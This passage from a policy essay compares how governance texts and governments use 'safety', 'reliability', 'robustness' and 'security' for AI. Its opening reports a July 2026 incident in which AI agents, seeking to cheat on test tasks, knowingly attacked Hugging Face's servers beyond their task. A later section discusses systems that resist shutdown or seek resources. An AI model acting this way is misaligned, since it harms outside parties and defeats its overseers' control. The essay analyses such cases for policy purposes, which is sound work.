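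The incident was also a security failure, and for Hugging Face it was an intrusion whatever the intruder's motives. The isolation did not hold, someone had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and a malicious dataset gave access to the company's servers.

The case for calling the incident a failure of alignment rests on the agents' recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's search for a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Stronger barriers might have stopped them but would not have changed those inclinations. The investigators call it a misalignment incident.

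The press used the language of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covers the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on the same day in August, and a caption there has the agents escaping OpenAI's control. The incident falls short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report uses the phrase, because Hugging Face was able to cut the agents off on 13 July. (OpenAI says that the compromise of its own systems went on after that date.)

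The incident was therefore a failure of reliability, security and alignment at once. Each description suggests a different repair: sound test tasks for reliability, real isolation for security and changes in training for alignment. The METR inquiry could not fully cover all three because its agreed terms excluded how well the safeguards worked. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the inquiry cannot show whether the agents had misgeneralised a goal, learned from a badly chosen reward or acquired the behaviour in some other way.

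### "Robust" in the 2015 research agenda

The word "robust" has sometimes covered much of what people now call AI safety. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) used it this way in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015. The agenda calls for systems that are guaranteed to be beneficial, in the sense that they "must do what we want them to do". It divides robustness into four areas, each with near-term and long-term problems, and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures.

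| Area | Near-term question | A long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a system which repeatedly modifies itself will keep within its limits |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Giving a powerful system human values that nobody can write out in full |
| Security | How can we stop unauthorised people manipulating it? | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
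| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Designing systems that do not resist shutdown or correction |

Validity separates this from ordinary reliability engineering. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They share Leveson's doubts about checking a specification, since "beneficial" has no formal definition to compare it with.

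The long-term part of the agenda explicitly covers misalignment and loss of control. A system that picks the best actions for finishing a task has reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once off. For similar reasons, it may seek resources and freedom of action. Russell and colleagues also discuss defending against attacks from "within" a system, a description that fits what OpenAI faced eleven years later. They call the whole programme "AI robustness research", even where it concerns machines that might surpass human abilities.

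Even this broad meaning of "robust" mostly excludes two rows of the table. The agenda includes job losses, legal liability and autonomous weapons, including their possible use by terrorists, but it places them under economics, law and ethics, which belong to the "beneficial" half of its title. A declaration that used only the word "robust" would leave them out, and its signatories might not know the 2015 definitions anyway.

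### A safety programme without adversaries

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited research proposals under the title *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as philanthropic partners. A learning-enabled system, such as a vehicle that recognises obstacles, has machine-learning components. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

The programme explained safety largely in terms of robustness and reliability. According to NSF, safety means making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous or unsafe behaviour. NSF's Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the question was how to build software that stays safe as it keeps adapting to new data, and the programme looked to bridges and aeroplanes for its principles.

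The American government's funding programme named for safety excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", as quoted by Qi and colleagues. A team could apply for money to study a stop sign covered in snow, but not one covered in a vandal's stickers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays for military research, funded work on attackers through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Someone who knew only the titles might expect the safety programme to be the one that covered attackers.

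The NSF call was broader in at least one respect, since the copy on the grants website Granted AI says that safety may in some cases require researchers to inspect a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. Such methods might one day show whether an agent is seeking the coin before anyone moves it.

### What the engineering words bring in

People who worry mainly about catastrophe can overlook harm that is already happening. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite invented precedents, and one system told bereaved travellers about a reduced fare that did not exist. Bengio and colleagues also record medical misdiagnoses and financial losses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses incident records from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to report harms to people's rights, physical safety and economic assets.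 The term "reliable" focuses discussion on those harms that result from AI errors, and a government whose hospitals and courts are just starting to use AI may care about these most.

The engineering terms also cover narrow systems, which do one job. The International AI Safety Report does not cover these systems, so it leaves out failures such as a car misreading a stop sign. The 2015 agenda and the NSF programme both included narrow systems.

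Reliability and robustness also have repeatable test methods, although these are still immature for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues describe systematic tests of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, but they point to work under way, including American tests of whether outsiders can hijack an agent and British tools for testing agents in closed environments.

Reliability engineering is also relevant to the extreme risks. The July 2026 incident began with faulty test tasks and a shared software store, and a careful reliability engineer might have caught both. That is a good reason to start with engineering but not to stop there, because OpenAI could have repaired both and still not known why its agents were willing to attack another company.

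### Why the stated scope matters more than the label

Documents with similar labels can cover very different risks, and a document's coverage can change while its title stays the same. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects between its 2025 and 2026 editions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" in its subtitle, yet its table of contents lists a section on assessing the risk of losing control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, the survey by Qi and colleagues, has one of the broadest adjectives in its title but treats value alignment, transparency and fairness only as background.

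An official who wants to know whether an agreement covers misuse or misalignment should therefore check whether the text names those subjects or excludes them. The label matters most when a text does not state its scope, because readers then assume their own. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include security, meaning protection against attackers. In this example, the policymakers who write the rules come from fields that treat safety and security separately, so they leave security out, even though both groups agreed on the term and neither decided to exclude that protection.

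## How do official definitions relate the three terms?

Official documents differ on which of the three terms contains the others. The ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI treat reliability as one part of "technical robustness and safety". The US Defense Department's principles list safety among the things to be tested under the heading "Reliable". A negotiator can therefore find official support for either arrangement.

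The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The European Commission's expert group also published its guidelines in 2019. The Defense Department adopted its principles in 2020, and NATO adopted similar ones in 2021. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American measurement agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Three more texts date from 2024: the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI, the EU AI Act, and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU.

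| Text | Operative words | How the terms relate |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | "robust, secure and safe" | Robustness and safety are equals; the principle does not mention reliability |
| EU expert group | "technical robustness and safety" | Robustness and safety are equals, and reliability is a component of the pair |
| US Defense Department, "Reliable" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | Safety comes under reliability |
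| NATO, "Reliability" | "safety, security, and robustness" | Safety and robustness both come under reliability |
| NIST framework | "valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient", and four other items | Reliability and safety are separate, and reliability is the base |
| UN resolution | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Safety is in the title; reliability is one quality in a longer list |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" | Robustness appears without the other two |
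| Council of Europe convention, Article 12 | "reliability" | Reliability appears without the other two |

### Safety and robustness as equals

A government that accepts the OECD principle does not have to decide whether robustness includes safety, because the principle requires both. Under the principle, systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk under "foreseeable use or misuse", which would cover a poisoner's use of a chatbot if the developer could have foreseen it. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. The principle therefore covers misuse and something close to loss of control, although its heading uses only ordinary engineering terms.

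The EU expert group divided "technical robustness and safety" into four parts: resistance to attack, fallback plans and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. It defined a reliable system as one that works properly across a range of inputs and situations. That is close to what engineers usually call robustness, so the two terms may overlap in meaning even in a text that uses both.

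### Safety under reliability

Under the Defense Department's principle, AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers will check their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. NATO's version replaces effectiveness with robustness. Testing safety and performance together for a defined use suits a buyer of military equipment. An officer deciding whether to accept a mine-detection system wants to know whether the crew can depend on it for that job, and a system that endangers the crew fails the test even if it detects mines well.

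General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since they have no short list of defined uses and the principle does not call for testing outside the defined uses. The Defense Department partly addressed the problem in a separate principle, "Governable", which says that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If diplomats copied only the word "reliable" from the American list into an international text, they would omit this protection.

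NIST arranged the terms differently. Its framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, so an organisation needs reliability but must establish safety separately. NIST does not list robustness as its own characteristic and discusses it under "valid and reliable". Two parts of the American government, three years apart, therefore differed on whether reliable AI is safe AI, so foreign delegations have no single American definition to refer to.

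The UN resolution uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" as its umbrella term. The preamble defines the phrase with adjectives including "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical", and limits it to non-military AI. The two texts in the table that treat safety as part of reliability both concern military AI, so the UN's definition does not apply to the systems they cover.

### The missing words in the AI Act

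The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, cover both safety and reliability, though the heading of Article 15 contains neither word. Article 15 requires these systems to perform "consistently" throughout their life, which is most of what engineers mean by reliability. Article 9 requires developers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to stop the system.

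The Act also divides robustness in two. It uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to people who tamper with training data or craft deceptive inputs. A stop sign covered in snow is therefore a robustness problem, while one covered in a vandal's stickers is a cybersecurity problem. An official comparing the Act with another country's rules would have to read at least three of the AI Act's articles to cover everything that "robust" or "safe" might mean in those rules.

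### How "safety" became "reliability" in the Council of Europe convention

In drafts of the Council of Europe's convention, one word replaced another over about two years. The committee's chair proposed the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in June 2022. One article listed ten duties, and the eighth was to ensure "adequate safety, security, data quality, data integrity, data security, cybersecurity and robustness requirements". Reliability was not on the list.

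In January 2023 the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the duty its own article, headed "Principle of Safety". By July the heading was "Safety, security and robustness". The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) marks this article with an asterisk to show that the chair had drafted it with the secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed it.

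The heading changed to "Reliability and trust" in December 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which records the outcome of the second reading. The whole provision was in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. Safety still appeared twice, once among the qualities to promote and once in a list of requirements that had grown from seven items to eleven.

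The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) had a draft of the convention by March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature that September. Article 12 is now headed "Reliability". Governments are to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, and these could include requirements for "adequate quality and security". The article mentions neither safety nor robustness.

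The negotiators therefore considered "safety" and for a time used it as the heading. The duty also became weaker. Under the early drafts, governments were to ensure that adequate requirements were in place, whereas under the final article they are to promote reliability, with suggestions of what that might involve. The softer wording first appeared in the December draft, alongside the new heading. This timing does not show that dropping "safety" weakened the duty, because governments that wanted a lighter obligation may have asked for both changes, or different governments may have asked for each.

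The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, reintroduces safety. It describes assuring reliability through measures on "robustness, safety, security, accuracy and performance", and adds that AI systems should be "secure and safe by design". Developers and others responsible for AI should, it says, treat security and safety as core requirements throughout a system's life. The commentary therefore uses reliability as the broader term, as NATO does. It can guide interpretation of the treaty, but it cannot add a duty that governments left out.

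The published record does not show why the negotiators chose "reliability" for the heading. The drafts do not name the governments that asked for the change, and the commentary explains the article's purpose but not its heading. The negotiators are unlikely to have been avoiding the word "safe" in general, since the next article has been called "Safe innovation" in every draft since July 2023 and in the final treaty. They may have wanted a broad heading for a lengthening list, or one that sounded less like regulation, but both explanations are guesses.

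The heading still affects how people describe the treaty. An academic article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the treaty's principles as human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection, reliability and risk management. Someone who read only that list would not learn that the drafters had discussed safety.

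### The joint EU–US vocabulary

The EU and the United States have tried to settle such differences in advance. Experts from their Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021 to coordinate policy, compiled a shared glossary, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Its first edition defines 65 terms. For most of them, it gives an EU definition, a US definition and the version the experts agreed on, so readers can see the compromises.

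| Term | EU proposal | US proposal | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs it has not met in training or testing | An initial estimate is close to later estimates | The EU's |
| Robustness | The system is technically sound and takes account of its social setting, so that good intentions do not end in unintentional harm | The system keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances | Both combined |
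| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents, including those that follow from giving a system the wrong objective | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The US's |
| Security | None | Mechanisms that protect confidentiality, integrity and availability | The US's |

The American entry for reliability is a statistical definition. It would suit a figure that officials later revise, such as economic growth, but has little to do with whether a machine works. The experts took the American entries for robustness and safety from the 2022 ISO/IEC glossary, which also defines reliability, but they left that definition out of their comparison.

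The agreed definitions therefore overlap, and the glossary has no rule for choosing among the three terms. A system that handles inputs it has never encountered counts as reliable, although most engineers would call it robust. Robustness includes avoiding unintentional harm, which is a large part of safety. Suppose an AI system that sorts recycling encounters a new kind of battery, crushes it and starts a fire. Under the joint vocabulary, this is a failure of reliability (the input was new), of robustness (the harm was unintentional) and probably of safety (people and property were in danger).

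The agreed definition of safety, which was the American one, covers danger from any source, whereas the EU's proposal was limited to accidents. But the EU's proposal, which came from a 2016 text by Amodei and colleagues, was the only definition in the table that mentioned a system with the wrong objective. The agreed definition covers such a system only if it causes danger under the "defined conditions", so its coverage depends on how those conditions are defined.

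The experts also set aside 41 "pending" terms, including "harm", "risk" and "misuse", because legislators or other official bodies were still working on them. The two sides had therefore agreed on a definition of safety but not on which harms make a system unsafe. They had said that they were not aiming for complete harmonisation and that their legal systems might sometimes need different definitions.

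The experts defined "trustworthy AI" by combining the EU and American definitions. The EU's has three components (lawful, ethical and robust), and the American one is NIST's list. The experts included "robust", "reliable" and "safe" in the combined entry without specifying how the terms relate or whether one ranks above the others. This let each side keep its own wording, which may have been the quickest way to agree.

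A second edition followed in April 2024. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reported its release after the council's sixth meeting. The experts amended 24 terms and added 13, including "prompt" and "deep fake" but not "harm", "risk" or "misuse". They neither added nor amended "reliability", "robustness", "safety" or "security". They did add a sentence about respect for human rights and democratic values to the entry for "trustworthy AI".

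Before the second edition, outsiders sent 34 contributions, which commented on 41 of the original 65 terms. The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes the lack of comment on the other 24 as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, since people may ignore a definition because they agree with it, find it unimportant, or expect nobody to use it. The experts also rejected some proposals that did not meet their criteria, so a definition could stay the same even if some people objected to it.

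It is unclear whether officials still use the vocabulary in the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's page for the second edition gives no information about who applies it. The project shows that two allies could produce a joint list of terms within a few years, but there is no public evidence that the list changed how either side wrote laws or tested systems.

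### Two delegations and one electricity grid

Governments that sign the same text can still carry it out differently. The EU and the United States both signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, and its commentary lets each party apply the principles in a way that suits its own legal system. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) began with the AI Act, which already has detailed rules on robustness and risk. A party without such a law could also claim to be promoting reliability by pointing to quality checks and security requirements, the two examples in Article 12.

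A joint testing project would expose the difference. Suppose two delegations agree to share tests of "reliable AI" for running electricity grids. One follows NATO's usage and assumes that reliability includes safety. The other follows ISO's and takes "reliable" to mean that the system does its specified job of keeping the grid stable. During a simulated storm, the AI system prevents a regional blackout by cutting power to a hospital. The first delegation records a serious failure and the second records a success, though both have kept to the agreement.

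The delegations could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the agreement that stated whether reliability includes safety and which outcomes count as failures. Agreeing on that sentence might have taken months, and one delegation might have refused to sign. Leaving it out let them reach an agreement sooner, but their engineers will have to settle these questions when they compare results, perhaps without the authority to do so.

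## Why do some governments avoid the word "safety", and why do others keep it?

The Council of Europe's negotiators published no reason for taking "safety" out of a treaty heading. The British and American governments did give reasons when they renamed their AI institutes in 2025, but the reasons differed. Britain replaced "safety" with "security", and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation". Neither chose "robust" or "reliable".

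### How the US government dropped the word

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the title of an earlier summit. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that he associated "safety" with overregulation and censorship. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He said his government would not let American AI become a tool of censorship, and he criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He argued that keeping an adult from an opinion the government considers misinformation is very different from keeping a predator away from a child online.

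Vance objected to policies he associated with the word "safety", but did not claim that AI was harmless. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

Axios reported that staff of the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, were not invited to Paris. The administration was also preparing to include them in its mass dismissals of recently hired federal employees. The dismissals are weak evidence of hostility to safety work in particular, because they affected the whole government and most of the institute's staff were recent recruits.

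In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had changed the research agreements it signs with members of the institute's consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the institute. The new version no longer listed "AI safety" among the partners' tasks and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". The following month, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. Unlike a speech or a new name, the revised agreement changed the description of the partners' work, but it doesn't show that any partner abandoned a project.

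The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks. CAISI would help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. "Safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name, and "robust" and "reliable" do not appear.

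Lutnick's own explanation is hard to follow. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators, but then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick does not seem to have objected to the scientists, since Fortune (2025) reports that he strongly praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing.

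Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a clearer motive in July. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating the safety of models. In his view, NIST had strayed from its purpose by running "x-risk evals", tests for threats to humanity's existence. He wanted it to go back to writing standards and developing the science of measurement, after which companies could run "all the evals that they ever imagined". He objected to a standards agency running the tests and to the kind of danger it was testing for, but not to testing itself.

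NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026. It said the new name reflected "the group's newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing trend away from safety. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreements that members now sign allow them to describe their role only in an approved statement, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A university that announced it was working with the consortium on "AI safety" would therefore be breaking its agreement, even if that were a fair description of its research. NIST expects much of the consortium's earlier work to continue.

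### Britain's reasons for "security"

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name reflects the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says that the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and that a new team will study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

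Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. Fortune, however, wrote that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias and disinformation. Politico found that the institute had changed its own language in several places, which fits Fortune's account a little better, although changes to its website don't prove that its research changed.

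In Britain, "security" officially includes loss of control, although TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took the institute's new name to mean a shift towards defending against cyberattacks. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report by name, warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said that the country must not ignore them. The institute's first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included preventing misuse and keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

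Some observers have inferred that Britain also wanted to please Washington. Fortune placed the renaming within an "innovation-first trend" after Vance's speech, and noted that Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris declaration. The timing fits, but arranging a new team with the Home Office would probably take more than three days, so Kyle may have decided on the change before Vance spoke. He could still have been anticipating the new American administration's views, which it had not hidden.

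### India and the argument for access

India's government has kept the word "safety" but has given other goals at least equal weight. It announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued at the Paris summit, which he co-hosted, that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

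The argument is partly about which harms to count. Suppose nurses in a rural district with no doctor write 10,000 prescriptions a year and get the dose wrong in 5% of them, or 500. With a chatbot's help, they would get 2% wrong, or 200. A regulator who considers only the chatbot may refuse to approve it because of those 200 errors, leaving patients with 500. Officials in a country like this have reason to suspect that "safety", as richer countries use it, ignores the harm people suffer from not having the technology. Some also fear, as Brookings observed, that regulatory barriers will exclude them.

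This works well for ordinary errors, because the district's patients bear both the risk and the benefit, but less well for extreme risks. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the disease could reach countries that never had access to the model, and those with the weakest hospitals might suffer most. Development is therefore a good reason to add access to the agenda, but not to drop extreme risks from it.

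A government can make this argument and still use the word "safety". The full title of the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution combines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with sustainable development, and developing countries accepted both parts.

Several richer countries also chose "safety" for their institutes. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. France's institute has *sécurité* in its name, which can mean either "safety" or "security". These founding names are only a rough guide to usage in late 2026, because governments can easily rename their institutes. In November 2026 Britain's was still called the AI Security Institute and was part of the Cabinet Office. Either name would suit its stated mission of giving governments a scientific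 understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### Reasons for avoiding the word, and the replies

Officials have stated some of the reasons for avoiding "safety", while observers have inferred others from what officials did.

| Reason | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| The word has become partisan | Inferred from Republican attacks on the Biden administration's AI policy |
| It suggests speculative risks or regulation | Stated by Vance and Kratsios |
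| People confuse it with control of content | Kyle and Vance both raised the subject; the confusion itself is an inference |
| Companies can measure reliability and sell it | Kratsios stated the case for measurement; the commercial motive is mostly inferred |
| Engineers and armed forces already use the other terms | Inferred from their documents |
| Access and development matter as much as extreme risk | Stated by Modi, as a priority and not as an objection to the word |

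The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". An American official who wants a testing programme to survive a change of government therefore has good reason to avoid the word "safety" in its name. A new name may have saved the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name because of bipartisan support.

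A replacement for "safety" can also become partisan. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, was disappointed that "reliability" replaced "safety" in the bill she co-sponsored. Her party won the November 2026 midterm elections, so the new Congress may want to restore "safety". The dispute is also American, and other governments, such as Japan's or Kenya's, have little reason to join it unless they need the United States' signature.

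**Speculation and regulation.** Business groups shared Vance's view. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from "addressing AI as inherently a safety issue". To people with this view, "safety" suggests rules imposed to prevent disasters that may never happen.

However, CAISI's "demonstrable risks" include biological and chemical ones, and officials assessing these also rely heavily on tests and expert judgement about attacks they hope will never happen. People find out whether a speculative risk is real by testing for it. Before July 2026, many people might have called it speculative that AI agents would attack an outside company without being told to.

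The word "safety" is also less closely tied to regulation than it seems. Neither the American nor the British institute had regulatory powers when "safety" was in its name. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, uses "robustness" in the heading of Article 15, so engineering terms do not protect companies from regulation.

A politician who dislikes content moderation might understandably be suspicious of an AI safety institute, because social media companies often call their moderators "trust and safety" teams. AI safety and content moderation do overlap, since developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and people disagree about which ones they should refuse. TechRadar's explanation of what "safety" covers included misinformation spread by chatbots.

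Kyle dealt with this by saying plainly that the institute did not work on freedom of speech, which he could have said under the old name. Changing the vocabulary has not removed the subject of speech in the United States either. A request to reduce "ideological bias" is a request about what AI systems say, and one of the renamed consortium's six groups studies misinformation and has "bias" in its title.

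One reason to avoid "safety" may be that reliability is easier to measure and sell. A hospital can write into a contract that a chatbot must give the right dose in 99.5% of test cases, and can refuse to pay if it does not. It would struggle to write a similar clause about loss of control. Kratsios wanted standards that a whole industry could adopt, and one of the consortium's groups will develop tools to check whether an AI system "meets its design requirements". This is very close to what engineers mean by reliability, although the group's title does not use the word. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* describes plans to "corner a new AI trust industry", so ministers see a market for assurance, though they called it trust rather than reliability.

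But companies measure and sell safety too. Carmakers advertise their crash-test ratings, and airlines would lose customers if they stopped caring about accident rates. CAISI's evaluations also measure cyber and biological capabilities. Measurement does favour risks that people already know how to test for, and officials who work only on these may put off the harder ones indefinitely.

"Reliable" is a familiar word to people who buy military equipment. An army wants some of its systems to cause harm, so "safe AI" can sound odd in a discussion of weapons, whereas "reliable AI" does not. Many civilian agreements on AI also exclude military uses. A government that wanted to discuss military AI with a rival might therefore start with engineering terms such as "robust" and "reliable".

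The professions that use the word "reliable" still use "safety" as well. The Defense Department lists safety among the things to test under the heading "Reliable". Engineers such as Leveson have argued for decades that safety and reliability need separate analysis, so a diplomat who adopts only one of the words leaves out part of what these professions do.

### Reasons for keeping the word

Governments that keep "safety" have rarely had to justify it, so the case for the word comes mainly from observers and from its definition.

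One reason to keep "safety" is that it refers directly to harm, whereas "reliable" refers to a specification that may not mention the harm. But "safety" has no natural boundary. Bias, misinformation and job losses are also harms, and a government that includes them under "safety" may lose the support of people who would gladly have helped it guard against biological weapons. Kyle chose a narrower word to avoid this problem.

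Another reason to keep "safety" is that it includes misuse and loss of control without anyone having to list them. Without the word, coverage depends on which risks are listed, and the lists differed in the two renamings. Kyle's statement mentioned dangers from the models themselves. The Commerce Department's statement covered misuse by referring to weapons and cyberattacks, but it mentioned covert or malicious behavior only in adversaries' AI systems. It didn't mention that an American system might escape its operators' control. CAISI could still study this, since a press statement does not limit its research, but outsiders could not hold it to a task that nobody had announced.

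A careful text can name these dangers under any title, as Kyle's statement does. But someone has to insist on naming them each time, and in an international negotiation that person may be tired, outvoted or absent.

A third reason to keep the word is that researchers already have a literature, conferences and job titles that use "AI safety", and the International AI Safety Report gives governments a common reference. Kyle relied on the report ten days after removing "safety" from his institute's name. A government that changes its vocabulary can still use this work, but new officials may not know to look for it. But the existing community is concentrated in a few rich countries, and newcomers may feel that accepting its name means accepting its priorities. They might find a term without this history more welcoming. This is plausible, but the two renamings are no evidence either way, because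 both governments already belonged to the community.

### The American position after the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made it harder to describe loss of control as a distant worry. Trump's remarks on the subject varied that September. On 13 September, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he opposed a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. A day later, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. The same month, he told Nvidia's chief executive on speakerphone in front of a conference audience that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *'China has no guardrails'* (Financial Express).

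On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's headline quoted the phrase "robust internal control", in which "robust" describes a company's procedures rather than its AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

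Trump sounded more open to safeguards in November. He said in a television interview that the risks of AI were manageable and that he did not "mind guardrails", and he offered to work on them with Democrats, who had just won the midterms. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented this as a sign of openness. Duster's report shows that he had made such a remark before, and the election gave him a reason unrelated to AI agents to repeat it.

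Whether concern about safety returned under another name depends on the danger in question. Concern about weapons and cyberattacks persisted throughout. CAISI was responsible for addressing both from its first day, and NIST announced that the consortium's chemical and biological security group would restart in May 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The accord added outside scrutiny of how American companies manage their own systems, which the 2025 statement had lacked. That scrutiny could cover loss of control, or it could amount to an auditor confirming that a company has followed its own procedures, whatever those are.

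"Guardrails" is even vaguer. AI developers use the word for the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, while politicians use it for laws. Trump has used it to describe himself. An agreement to have guardrails would settle less than an agreement on reliability, because reliability at least has a definition and some tests.

Trump also attached a condition in November, opposing any regulation that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said that China "has no guardrails". That is wrong, since China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and TC260 writes detailed standards for it. But a president who thinks China has no safeguards will find it harder to accept new ones at home.

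## Do the United States and China mean the same things by these words?

China's rules on AI use the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security, throughout. A Chinese reader can usually tell which is meant from the neighbouring words. *Shipin anquan*, for example, is food safety, and *guojia anquan* is national security. A noun after *anquan* can also help, though not always. An *anquan shigu* is an accident, but an *anquan shijian*, or *anquan* "incident", may be an accident or an attack.

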